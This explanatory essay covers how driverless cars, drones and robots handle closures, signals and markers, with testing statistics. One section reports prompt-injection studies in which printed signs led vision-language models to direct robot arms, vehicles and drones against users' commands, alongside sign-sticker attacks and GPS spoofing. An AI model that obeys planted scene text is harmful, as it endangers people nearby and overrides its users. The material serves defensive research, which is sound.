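Reordering the car's priorities couldn't have prevented this, because the car was designed to rely on the agent's answer, and that answer was wrong. Requiring the car's own detector to agree with the agent before the car moves would help less than multiplying their error rates suggests. If each is wrong in 1% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 1 case in 10,000, but the car asks for help when its detector is uncertain, so the detector is least reliable in those cases. A safer rule is to keep the car stopped as soon as an agent answers "yes" and have a second agent check any "no".

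The vehicles may also have had trouble recognising the signal. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo met the school district in December to review data on buses' light patterns. The crash investigators had not yet named a probable cause when they published their preliminary findings in March 2026.

NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles on 6 November 2026 to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified occurred after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

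The period after the fix was much longer than the period before it, so the rate of incidents could have fallen even though most came after the fix. If there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the 12 months after, for example, the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to 2.5. Waymo's reply also has a weakness, because a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation. Violations continued after the fix, and at least one, the January case, had a cause the recall hadn't covered.

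### Do human drivers do better?

Human drivers often pass school buses illegally too. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo, four before it and one after. Waymo's chief safety officer claimed that the company's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, he also praised the Austin district for reducing violations by human drivers from more than 10,000 a year.

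Cameras on the buses record violations by people and robotaxis alike, so the comparison is fairer than one between closure entries and crashes, but it still requires the number of encounters. Over a 180-day school year, 10,000 violations is about 56 a day. Waymo's 19 violations over 14 school weeks come to about 0.27 a day, roughly one two-hundredth of that. Waymo's cars therefore did better than human drivers in that period only if they made up more than one in 200 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. The 10,000 figure predates the reduction, so Waymo's cars would need a larger share to do better than today's human drivers.

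Waymo also says its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country. If the number is 2,000 a week, the 12 citations in seven weeks mean one for about every 1,200 encounters. That failure rate is high for a marker that protects children crossing the road, and the true rate could be higher, because some violations go unrecorded and some of those encounters may have been with buses that weren't loading.

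### The officer hidden by traffic

Waymo's hand-signal recall, 26E087, involved a signal that had disappeared from view, whereas the school-bus software could still see the signal but gave something else priority. On 8 May 2026, a police officer directing traffic by hand signalled a Waymo to stop at an intersection, and it did. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, and the intersection looked clear to the car. It moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to the car news site AutoSpies.

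Waymo's report, republished as Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), probably describes the same crash. It also places the crash in May, at an Austin intersection where police were directing traffic. The Waymo stopped, then set off after the cross traffic had cleared, and was travelling at 8 miles per hour. An officer had sent the other car through. Both cars needed towing, but no one reported an injury. The report doesn't mention a signal to stop or a hidden officer, so someone who read only this report could take the crash for an ordinary failure to yield.

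The obstruction shows why it is dangerous for a car to forget an officer's order. Police often direct traffic because drivers can't see enough to navigate safely on their own. If the car drops the order as soon as the officer is out of sight, it goes back to relying on that same limited view.

The recall covered 4,488 vehicles. Waymo began sending the update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times. The police tape incident in Phoenix came two weeks later. If that car had detected the tape before it fell, the software's ability to keep track of a hidden officer did not extend to fallen tape.

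### What it takes to remember an order

Driving software keeps a list of the objects around the car and updates it with every sweep of the sensors. It deletes any object it hasn't detected for a while, so that the list doesn't fill up with pedestrians who have left. Suppose it deletes objects after one second. A 12-metre bus crossing in front of an officer at 5 metres per second hides the officer for about 2.4 seconds, so the software deletes the officer from the list. If it stored "told to stop" as a property of the officer, it deletes the order too.

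The order therefore needs an entry of its own, which records who gave it, which lane it applies to and where the car has to wait. Halder and colleagues' temporal logic includes an operator called "since", which fits this kind of memory. The order is in force if the car has received no release since the signal to stop. A program can update that at every step:

in force now = stop signal now, or (in force a moment ago and no release now)

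Storing this takes one bit per order, but deciding what counts as a release, and what to do if none comes, is much harder.

An order may lapse without a release, for instance if the officer gets into a patrol car and leaves. A timer is the simplest solution, but no single setting works well. After five seconds, the officer may still be standing behind a row of crossing cars. With a limit of five minutes, the car could block the junction long after the police have gone. Ending the order on positive evidence works better, such as seeing the officer leave the road and other cars follow the traffic lights for a full cycle. Losing sight of the officer isn't enough. If the car still can't tell after a minute or two, it can ask remote staff, who would ideally check with the police rather than rely only on the car's cameras.

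The distinction between permission and prohibition applies here, as it does to wires and beacons. If the car stays put only while it sees a raised hand, it will drive on when a passing bus blocks its view, just as a flat battery in a keep-out beacon would let a machine in. If the car must see a wave before moving again, the bus only delays it.

But the car must then recognise a wave that is meant for it. An officer at a busy junction makes many gestures, most of them to other drivers. If the officer waves 30 times to others while the car waits, and the software has an independent 1% chance of taking each wave as its own, the chance of at least one false release is

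1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26

or 26%. The software can reduce this by also checking which way the officer is facing and whether the cars beside it have started to move.

It also has to decide whose wave to obey. The earlier rule lets only the officer who gave an order, or a superior, lift it, so the car gets stuck when a colleague of the same rank takes over. If the designer relaxes that rule, the software still has to handle Hogan's case, in which the person waving the car through a red light isn't a police officer.

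## Removed, forged and false markers

A passer-by who waves a taxi through a red light may mean well, but the gesture works just as well for a prankster. Few markers carry any proof of who put them there. Anyone can take a cone away, cover a sign or print a new one, and the effect depends on whether the marker forbids entry or permits movement:

| | Marker that forbids entry | Marker that permits movement |
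|---|---|---|
| Someone removes or hides it | The machine enters | The machine stops |
| Someone forges it | The machine stops or stays trapped | The machine enters |

A single alteration can both remove a real boundary and create a false one. For example, turning an arrow board to point the other way directs vehicles out of the open lane and into the closed one.

Removing a marker takes no skill. A thief who takes one cone from a freeway closure leaves the same 80-metre gap as a lorry that knocks one over. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens, and researchers have mostly studied altered signs instead.

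### Stickers on stop signs

In the best-known experiment, black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a classifier misread it in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle, according to *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports that the classifier mistook the sign for a speed limit sign.

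A classifier only has to label a picture of a sign, but a car needs a detector, which must also find the sign in the whole scene. The first team shared its data with critics, who replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017).

Neither side had tested a car that people could buy. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent models from popular brands in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in February 2025. They rebuilt three published methods of hiding a sign, including the 2017 stickers, and made two versions of each. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph signs (one car did both), which gave 30 combinations of method, version, car and sign.

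The altered sign had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. The other two both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs, and one of them used the 2017 method. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original researchers tested their methods on unfamiliar software.

For an owner of the affected car, though, the relevant figure is 100%, and the owner can't look it up because Wang and colleagues agreed with the manufacturers not to name the models. The failures are also less conclusive than they look, since a method that fails three times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 63%, at the 95% confidence level.

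The cars drove at 5 miles per hour across a sunny rooftop car park. At that speed they took about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 miles per hour. The camera therefore had about five times as many chances to recognise the sign as it would have on an ordinary street, so a method that failed in the car park might work on a street.

### What happens when the car remembers a sign

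The number of chances matters because three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after it was hidden. Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. The three cars cleared the sign from memory only after passing its position. Ordinary tracking software typically drops a hidden object within three seconds.

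To hide a sign from such a car, an alteration has to work every time the camera could recognise the sign. A false sign has to work only once. Suppose the car gets ten independent looks. An alteration that works in 90% of looks hides the sign for the whole approach with a probability of

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or 35%. A false sign that the car recognises in only 10% of looks gets into its memory with a probability of

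1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or 65%. Real looks resemble one another, so the true difference is smaller. Even so, when Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some published attacks that had seemed to work 50% to 90% of the time fell to 6.6% or less. The car whose stop sign disappeared was one of the three with a memory, so in those runs the stickers must have worked all the way to the sign.

A car needs this kind of memory to keep obeying an officer hidden behind a bus. But the same memory can make it obey a brief forgery for as long as a real order. The next real speed limit sign replaces a false one, but nothing similar cancels a false "road closed" sign if the car never passes it.

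### Printed words that misdirect robots

A vision-language model can read signs its designers didn't anticipate, and it can follow instructions on them that the designers didn't intend it to obey. Security researchers call this prompt injection, in which text that a model processes acts as an instruction even though it doesn't come from the user.

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, photographed a table with three coloured baskets and asked three models to plan a robot arm's next move. The correct answer was always to put a fruit in the blue basket. In 5,670 trials, they tested 20 misleading printed notes on the table and one harmless one ("Have a nice day!").

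The misleading notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. Some were false boundary markers that forbade use of the blue basket or declared it out of service. Notes that forbade use of the correct basket and notes that claimed to come from an authority were among the kinds that worked on all three models.

Gemini followed the notes more often when the user's command was more detailed, in 41.2% of trials when the command gave the whole sorting rule and 21.3% when it named only the item type and the basket. In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. The models had therefore read the text correctly but followed it instead of the user's command, so better cameras wouldn't prevent these attacks.

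No arm moved in these trials, and all three models are now old. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) came closer to a working machine by putting an obstacle in front of a small robotic vehicle whose language model had to choose between commands such as "continue" and "stop". Without a misleading sign, GPT-4o wrongly chose the command to proceed about 4% of the time, compared with 88% with a printed sign on the obstacle and 93% with the sign beside it. For InternVL, an openly available model, the rate rose from 17% to 54% with the sign on the obstacle and 42% with the sign beside it.

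In one case, GPT-4o's output stated that the vehicle could crash if it moved forward, then gave the command to proceed because the sign suggested this was safe. The team evaluated the models on photographs from the vehicle's camera, so the percentages seem to be rates of wrong commands rather than collisions.

In a simulation, Burbano and colleagues also gave a drone two roofs to land on, one clear and one covered in debris. The drone always chose the clear roof until they put a sign on the debris-covered one, which it then chose in 92% of runs. Some simple signs failed, so the researchers had to search for wording and colours that worked.

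*Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of wearable devices that might, for example, guide a user to an exit, tested 12 models and found that vulnerability also varied widely between models and between tasks. Misleading text tended to work better when it fitted the scene.

None of these experiments measured how often such signs would work on robotaxis. A car with separate collision avoidance would probably still brake for an obstacle, however its language model interpreted a sign. But that protects a boundary only if there is something solid behind it, which would not be the case if someone taped a "proceed" sign to a cone at the entrance to an empty closed street.

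Samarakoon and colleagues tested three defences. Instructing the model to ignore text in the scene was 75% to 100% effective, depending on the model, and a two-stage check was 85% to 100% effective. Masking all text before the image reached the model was 100% effective. Masking has little effect on a sorting robot's work unless the robot has to read labels. For a taxi, masking all text would block forged signs but also hide real ones, such as "exit 14 closed".

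### False satellite positions

A geofence has no sign to alter, so an attacker has to change the machine's estimate of its own position. This is called spoofing, and *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) explains how it works. The attacker transmits imitation satellite signals stronger than the real ones, and the receiver locks on to them and calculates a false position. Civilian GPS signals carry no proof that they come from a satellite.

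False signals that make drones calculate a position 40 metres west of the true one in effect move a no-fly zone 40 metres east. A drone flying east towards the zone stops when its calculated position reaches the boundary, by which time it is 40 metres inside. A drone flying west towards the opposite side stops 40 metres too early. *Efficacy of Asynchronous GPS Spoofing Against High Volume Consumer GNSS Receivers* (2022) points out that a drone's return-to-home function relies on the same calculated position, so it too can lead the drone to the wrong place.

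A rule that makes a drone land when it loses the satellite signal doesn't protect it from spoofing, because the false signal is strong and looks valid. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026), spoofing interfered with a mission by US Customs and Border Protection drones near the Mexican border.

The survey describes authenticated satellite signals as largely unavailable to civilian operators. Europe's Galileo satellites do broadcast data that lets civilian receivers check where a navigation message came from, but only if the receivers are designed to use it.

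### The salt circle

In March 2017 the artist James Bridle poured two rings of salt around a car near Mount Parnassus in Greece, a broken line on the outside and a solid one on the inside. In road markings, this pattern allows a driver to cross from the outside but not from the inside, so a car that obeyed the lines could enter but not leave. Bridle called the work *Autonomous Trap 001*.

The picture later circulated as fact. Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking site, found a Facebook post from July 2022, shared almost 100,000 times, that claimed a ring of salt could trap self-driving cars.

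The car in the picture was a research vehicle for building a self-driving car, and was not self-driving itself. VICE's *Meet the Artist Using Ritual Magic to Trap Self-Driving Cars* quotes Bridle as saying, "I don't actually have a self-driving car, unfortunately". Stefano Longo, a vehicle control specialist at Cranfield University, also wrote in *The Autonomous Vehicle Battle Between AI and its Application* (2017) that the car wasn't autonomous.

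*Cover's comment*, a journal's note on its cover picture, suggests the opposite. It describes how Bridle added cameras and neural networks to make the car self-driving. The accounts are consistent if this was the project's aim and the car could not yet drive itself on the day of filming. In that case, a person must have driven it into the circle, and the film doesn't show how software would respond.

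Nobody seems to have published a test of the circle on a robotaxi. The outcome would depend on whether the planner treats a solid line as a ban or as a penalty that a long enough delay outweighs. Longo thought existing technology could let a car recognise the trap.

### The cone protests

Six years later, in July 2023, a protest group called Safe Street Rebel stopped real driverless cars in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on the bonnets of empty Waymo and Cruise taxis. The protest came before an expected vote by a state regulator on expanding the service. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes a car that switched on its flashing lights and stayed where it was. The group had done this dozens of times within a few months. The regulator later approved the expansion by three votes to one.

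A Mission Local reporter watched the protesters stop one car from each company within 45 minutes. In the protesters' experience, company staff could arrive in as little as ten minutes to free a car. Cruise told Fortune (2023) that the cones had little impact on its fleet. A few stopped cars can block a street even though they are a small part of a fleet of hundreds.

It is less clear why the cars stopped. Neither company answered when NPR asked about it (KQED republished the report). *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones* (Stumpf, 2023) reports that Waymo said the protesters misunderstood how its cars work. The software may have treated the cone as a closure, as an obstacle directly ahead or as a sign that someone had tampered with the car. In the last two cases, a cardboard box might have stopped the car too, and a way to recognise genuine cones would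 not have helped.

Ziwen Wan, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine, told NPR that designers make driverless cars as conservative as possible because a safety violation would be so serious. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched the planning software of two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, for cases where such caution makes a car stop needlessly or abandon a manoeuvre because of harmless objects. They found nine flaws, seven of which could stop a car permanently.

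One flaw came from a safety buffer. Apollo's software keeps 40 centimetres away from every stationary obstacle, even one beside the lane, and then checks whether the remaining space is at least as wide as the car. Objects outside the lane can therefore make the software treat the lane as blocked even though the car would fit. In simulation, cardboard boxes or parked bicycles beside an empty road stopped a car permanently.

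Placing cones around a car is closer to a false boundary than putting one on its bonnet. A man in Denver did this to Waymos about 30 times after the company launched its service there in September 2026. He parked his Toyota in front of a Waymo, put cones around it and threw eggs, according to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*. His Toyota also blocked the way, so most of these incidents don't show whether the cones alone would have held the Waymo. But he did sometimes leave the Waymos blocked in by the cones.

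Legal protection is uneven. San Francisco prosecutors charged a man with vandalism over several incidents in 2025, including one in which he allegedly put a cone on a Waymo's sensors (Silicon Valley Daily, *Man Charged With Vandalizing Waymo Vehicles*, 2025). In Denver, a prosecutor called the repeated egging of Waymo cars a civil matter because it had caused no damage. Stumpf reported on 3 December that officials were still investigating (*Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*). Waymo put the cost of cleaning the cars and taking them out of service at up to $2,000.

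### Obeying and ignoring both have a price

Anyone with a cone can stop a car that obeys every cone. Programming the car to ignore cones from unknown people would make it ignore most real closures too, because a road crew's cone looks exactly like a stolen one.

Suppose a fleet meets 3,000 real closures and 30 false ones in a few months, and each false one takes a car out of service for 20 minutes. If the cars obey every closure, the fleet loses ten hours of taxi time to the false ones. A filter that dismisses 90% of the false closures, but also 1% of the real ones, saves nine of those hours and lets cars drive into 30 real closures. Saving nine hours doesn't justify that risk where people are working behind the cones. Pranksters would also learn which fakes the filter misses, so the share it dismisses would fall below 90%.

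Some unauthorised markers are useful. A resident who finds a fallen power line may put a bin and a piece of rope across the street before the police arrive. A car that ignores markers without official proof would drive over the rope.

Stopping when the road is open usually does less harm than driving into a closure, but it can trap a passenger with an attacker or leave a taxi blocking an ambulance. A sensible compromise is for the car to stop at any plausible closure, look for a detour, and drive past the marker only on strong evidence that this is allowed. The drawback is that each false stop lasts longer.

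### What each defence costs

Comparing several sensors works best against false positions. If a drone's satellite receiver shows that it has moved 30 metres sideways while its camera and motion sensors show it hovering, at least one of the readings is wrong. *Fast, Reliable, and Secure Drone Communication* (2021) describes a test with a DJI Phantom 4 in which such a comparison could detect spoofing within 10 metres and 250 milliseconds.

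Smaller shifts are harder to catch. Most defences for single drones ignore shifts of up to about 10 metres because they look like normal satellite error, according to *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*. Adding 10 metres to the margin can allow for these shifts, but it lengthens the earlier drone's margin from 57.5 to 67.5 metres and closes more airspace to legitimate flights.

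The comparison also produces false alarms. If the drone checks ten times a second and one check in a million is wrong, it lands needlessly about once every 28 hours of flight. With 100 drones in the air, that is three or four needless landings an hour. Designers can require several suspicious readings in a row before the drone lands, but this slows its response to real spoofing.

Adding sensors helps much less against a forged sign. The sign is a real object, so the camera and lidar both detect it, but neither can show who put it there.

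A map helps with permanent markers. If it shows a stop sign at a junction, the car can stop there even when stickers hide the sign from its camera. But the car will also stop needlessly at every junction where the city has removed the sign and nobody has updated the map. A new stop sign that isn't on the map is suspect, but a cone isn't suspect for that reason, because most temporary closures after a crash aren't on any map when the first car arrives.

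Digital signatures can show who issued a marker. A road agency uses a secret key to calculate a code from its closure message, and any car with the agency's public key can check the code. Changing one coordinate makes the check fail. Someone could still record a genuine message and broadcast it again a week later, so the signed part has to include the place and an expiry time.

Such checks suit messages to a fleet better than objects on a street. Burbano and colleagues argue that authentication needs a closed group of trusted people, such as the members of a household, and that this assumption breaks down on public streets and in disaster zones. Even if every police force had keys, an officer might reach a crash without the right device. A valid signature is therefore a good reason to trust a closure, but a missing one isn't a good reason to ignore it. (The designers of digital emblems for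 hospitals have the same difficulty with hospitals that haven't adopted one.)

Genuine messages can also fail the signature check because of expired keys or wrong clocks. If 2% fail, a car that discards them misses 2% of the closures sent to it and has to rely on cones and tape for those.

California's emergency messages to robotaxi companies may arrive by telephone or email, so an impostor could try to close a street to a fleet. The company can call the dispatch centre back on a known number before acting. If that takes 45 seconds, a car travelling at 25 miles per hour would cover about 500 metres. The company could instead apply the closure at once and cancel it if the call shows the message was fake, though this would cause some needless detours.

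Human confirmation can resolve cases that the software can't, such as a ring of cones around a single car. It works only while waiting is safe, and it requires staff. If 30 cars need help at once and five agents each take two minutes per car, the last cars wait 12 minutes for an answer.

A remote agent's answer can also be wrong. The agent who misidentified the school bus in Austin let a car pass it, and an agent who sees only the car's video can't tell a prankster's cone from a road crew's either. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo that got stuck at cones that weren't blocking its road. It asked remote staff for help twice, which made matters worse, and a roadside team eventually had to drive out. The car's trip took over ten minutes longer than it should have. An agent who can phone the road agency has better evidence than the video, but the call adds to the delay.

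Officers at the scene may have no link to those agents. Officers used their patrol cars to block a Waymo taxi at the traffic break in November 2026, and the California Highway Patrol said it had no contact with the company before or after, according to Potter in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*.

A barrier still works if someone steals the cones or covers the sign, so it is the best defence against removed and forged markers where a crossing could kill someone. It does nothing against false boundaries, and it delays ambulances and residents as well as robotaxis. For a closure of an hour or two, a fire engine parked across the street can act as the barrier if the crew can spare it and someone stays nearby to move it.

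## Testing a boundary and watching it in service

When no fire engine is available to block a street, the closure depends on how machines respond to tape and cones. People who rely on the closure can measure that response by staging encounters beforehand and counting real ones in service. A robotaxi company can do most of this itself, but a school district or road agency usually has to ask the company for results, so it needs to know which results would be convincing.

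### List the encounters first

If a car stops for new cones at noon, that is evidence about new cones at noon. Testers should therefore begin by listing the conditions in which machines will meet the boundary. Even a coarse list for a driverless car grows quickly:

| Condition | Values | Combinations so far |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | Cones, tape, sign, arrow board, officer's gesture | 5 |
| Spacing | Close, normal, widest allowed | 15 |
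| Damage | None, faded, partly missing | 45 |
| Light | Day, low sun, street lamps, darkness | 180 |
| Weather | Dry, rain, fog | 540 |
| Speed | 25, 45, 65 mph | 1,620 |
| Angle of approach | Straight, from the left, from the right | 4,860 |
| Competing hazard | None, merging lorry, queue ahead, ambulance behind | 19,440 |

At two minutes a run, trying each combination once would take 27 days of nonstop testing on a track. Some combinations make no sense (an officer's gesture has no spacing), but the list also leaves out changes during the encounter, such as tape falling down or a bus hiding an officer. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about school buses, NHTSA asked about cars that pass a bus as it prepares to load, while it is loading, as it finishes, or at any other time when its stop arm is out. Adding four such stages to the list would raise the total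 to 77,760 combinations.

Testers need far fewer runs if each pair of values, such as tape with rain or rain with darkness, only has to occur together once. For the table above, that takes at least 20 runs, and probably a few dozen in practice. But these runs can miss a fault that needs three conditions at once, such as faded cones, low sun and a merging lorry.

Runs chosen to find faults also give the wrong failure rate. Suppose a car fails in 0.1% of encounters in good conditions and 5% in bad ones, and one real encounter in ten happens in bad conditions. Its failure rate in service is then about 0.6%. Testers who split their runs equally between good and bad conditions would measure about 2.6%, and those who tested only in good conditions would measure 0.1%. To estimate the rate in service, testers have to weight the failure rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs.

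Some test runs need an open road, because a car that never moves would pass every test on a closed one. Tests should also include remote staff. In the January 2026 incident in Austin that the NTSB investigated, the car stopped for a school bus and passed it only after a remote agent gave the wrong answer, so a test that ended when the car stopped would have missed the failure.

### How many clean encounters are enough?

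Call an encounter without a crossing clean. If a machine fails in a share p of encounters, and the encounters are independent, the chance that n in a row are all clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Testers usually ask how high p could be before such a clean run would have less than a 5% chance of happening. Setting the expression to 0.05 and solving for p gives, when n is large,

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. It leads to these minimum numbers:

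| Failure rate to rule out | Clean encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 2.7 in a million | About 1.1 million |

The last row is the earlier target for a boundary with 1,000 encounters a day and at most one crossing a year. Collecting 1.1 million encounters there would take three years. In general, showing that crossings happen no more than once a year takes about three years with no crossings, unless testers can collect encounters faster than they occur in service.

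In 2016, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same formula to fatal crashes. They calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do.

If one crossing occurs in the test, it takes 473 encounters instead of 299 to support 99% reliability, and with two crossings it takes 628. Testers have to decide in advance how they will count, because they can't start again after every crossing until they get a clean run. A machine that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 5% chance of 299 clean encounters in one attempt, but about a 40% chance of at least one such run in ten attempts.

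### Seven cars in one night

The formula assumes that the encounters are independent, but encounters between one fleet's cars and one work zone are not. The 13 freeway entries in spring 2026, for example, happened on only three dates. On 18 May alone, seven cars entered closed lanes, all by driving between cones, so they probably all made the same mistake.

A common rule of thumb converts such a group into an equivalent number of independent encounters. If m cars meet each closure and the correlation between their outcomes is r, then

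equivalent number = total encounters ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With r = 0, the outcome for one car gives no information about the next. With r = 1, either all the cars at a closure cross or none do. Suppose 30 cars pass each of ten closures, and all 300 encounters are clean:

| Correlation, r | Equivalent number | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
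| 1 | 10 | 26% |

A company that reports 300 clean encounters may therefore have shown 99% reliability or only 74%, depending on how many different closures the cars passed, so an owner needs to know that number too.

Clustering also weakens evidence against a machine. If the 13 spring entries had been independent, the true average for a period of that length could be roughly 7 to 22 entries. If they amount to three occasions, the true average could be about 0.6 to 9 occasions. A later drop to a single occasion could easily be luck, so it would be weak evidence that a remedy worked.

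The simplest solution is to count each closure on each night as one trial, which fails if any car enters. The resulting failure rate is usually more useful to a road crew, which cares more about whether any car will drive in tonight than about how many will.

### What each kind of test can show

On a closed course, the cameras, brakes and markers are real, and nobody is working behind the cones. Testers can measure the distance at which the car recognises a cone at night or in rain, which an operator needs to calculate a safe speed. They can also stage a rare conflict, such as an ambulance coming up behind a car waiting for a school bus.

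Tests on closed courses are too slow to measure low failure rates. In early December 2025, Austin's school district lent Waymo its car park and seven buses from different makers. Waymo brought two cars and tested for four hours, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district's transport director said "another two or three violations" followed.

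Suppose each approach in that car park took two minutes, so the two cars made 240. If they still failed once in 1,200 encounters, the rough rate calculated earlier for autumn 2025, the chance of seeing even one violation was

1 − (1 − 1/1,200)²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.18

or 18%. A 95% chance would have taken about 60 hours. The test was still worth doing, because a fault triggered by one maker's lights could have shown up within minutes. But a clean afternoon could not show that the cars were ready to drive near children.

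Simulation makes it practical to do this many tests. Running each of the 19,440 combinations 299 times would take 22 years on one track. If each simulated run lasts 30 seconds, 1,000 computers working in real time could finish in about two days.

In 2021 Waymo published simulations of 72 fatal crashes that had happened in and around Chandler, Arizona. When its software replaced the driver who had started the crash, it avoided every one, and when it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82%. The simulations are useful evidence of how the software responds to other vehicles, but they provide little evidence about work zones, where the difficulty is often recognising the closure.

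A simulated cone looks the way a programmer drew it. If the software recognises that cone but misses a muddy one on a real freeway, a million simulated runs will not reveal the fault. The runs are highly correlated in that sense, and setting n to a million in the 3/n formula gives a bound only for the simulated world. Testers can check the simulator by staging some of its scenarios on a track and comparing, for example, how far away the car recognises the cones in each.

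In a replay, engineers feed recordings from real drives into new software. The recordings capture real conditions, such as mud on the cones, and the company can try a new release on every closure its fleet has ever recorded. But the recording doesn't change in response to the new software. If the old software drove through the cones and the new software brakes, the recorded pictures keep moving forward when the car should be standing still. Engineers have to simulate everything after that point, including what the driver behind would have done.

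Waymo combined real and simulated events in a 2020 report on 6.1 million miles of mostly supervised driving in Arizona. It counted 47 contacts with other vehicles, people or objects. Of these, 18 happened on the road and 29 came from simulations of what would have followed if the test driver had not taken over. A company could count entries into closed streets in the same way. Engineers should keep some recorded closures out of the training data, or the software may pass because it has already learned those streets.

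Formal proofs, such as those for control barrier functions and the PolyCARP polygon algorithms, cover every case that satisfies their assumptions, which no number of test runs can do. But they assume that the software already has the boundary's position, so they don't show whether a car will recognise the boundary.

Researchers can prove some things about the neural networks used for recognition, but mostly for small ones. In a well-known example from 2017, they proved properties of networks that help drones avoid collisions. Each network had only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, while a camera picture has millions of pixels. A deeper obstacle is that nobody can write down exactly which pictures contain police tape, so researchers can't state precisely what they would need to prove.

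Proofs are more promising for finding conflicts between rules. An engineer can use a program to check every state of a simplified planner for any in which the car has recognised an extended stop arm but moves anyway. This might have exposed the school-bus fault, provided the simplified planner included the feature that makes way for priority vehicles.

None of these methods can fully replace encounters with real closures, which are safer to test with trained staff behind the wheel. Waymo continued this kind of testing on freeways after the California ban, according to CBS News. When a driver takes over in front of a closure, testers should count the encounter as a crossing unless a replay shows that the car would have stopped.

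### Every release needs the tests again

A test result applies only to the software version tested. Waymo's school-bus fault, for instance, appeared only with a release that changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions, according to the recall report published by NHTSA. An engineer who retested only the prediction software might have found it improved, so the response to a stopped school bus also needed retesting, even though nobody had meant to change it.

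Repeating thousands of track runs for each release isn't practical, so a company can run every release through the replays and simulations, repeat a few dozen track tests, and then install it on a small part of the fleet. But with so few cars, only frequent faults are likely to show up quickly. Suppose a fleet meets 2,000 stopped school buses a week and 5% of its cars get the new version. Those cars would meet about 100 buses a week. If the new version commits one violation per 1,200 encounters, the company would wait 12 weeks on average to see the first.

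The fault in Waymo's August release may have gone unnoticed at first because the cars with the new version had too few encounters to reveal it. The first known violation came only after most of the fleet had that version, though Waymo hasn't published how many cars had it in the weeks before.

Some changes outside the car's software also require retesting. Changing the question on a remote agent's screen can change the agent's answers, and a new city may use cones or bus lights that the cars have never encountered. In its letter, NHTSA asked Waymo how it designs and changes the remote staff's interface. It also asked about every relevant change to the driving system since March 2020 and any that Waymo might make in the next 120 days.

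### What to record in service

After testing, the operator should record at least the following:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Every encounter, including uneventful ones | Calculating a failure rate |
| Place and time of the closure | Grouping cars that met the same one |
| Software version | Separating failures before and after a change |
| Distance at which the car recognised the marker | Spotting late recognition before it causes a crossing |
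| False stops and their length | Checking that fewer crossings don't simply mean more blocked roads |
| Remote agent's view, question and answer | Finding errors that the car didn't make |

The software version matters most during an update. Waymo told the Austin district on 5 November 2025 that its updates were in place, and the district's lawyer counted five more violations by 20 November. But the company was still installing the fix until 17 November. Without a record of the version each car was running, nobody can tell whether the fix failed or hadn't yet been installed in the cars involved.

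The operator should also define a near miss, such as a car that stops less than two metres from the tape. Near misses are more common than crossings, so they reveal a change sooner. Suppose a fleet averages one crossing and 20 near misses a month, and a new release doubles both. Two or more crossings happen by chance in 26% of ordinary months, so two crossings would probably not cause alarm. Forty or more near misses would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 months.

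A machine can't log a marker it failed to recognise, so its log is missing the worst encounters. The operator needs an independent list of closures, for instance from the road agency, to compare with where the cars drove. If the comparison shows that the cars passed closures 400 times but logged only 390 encounters, someone should watch the video of the other ten.

Crossings need an independent observer for the same reason. Waymo's own monitoring found the first known school-bus violation, which led to no citation. But NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the federal investigation began with news coverage. The Austin school district has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024, so it doesn't depend on Waymo to report violations.

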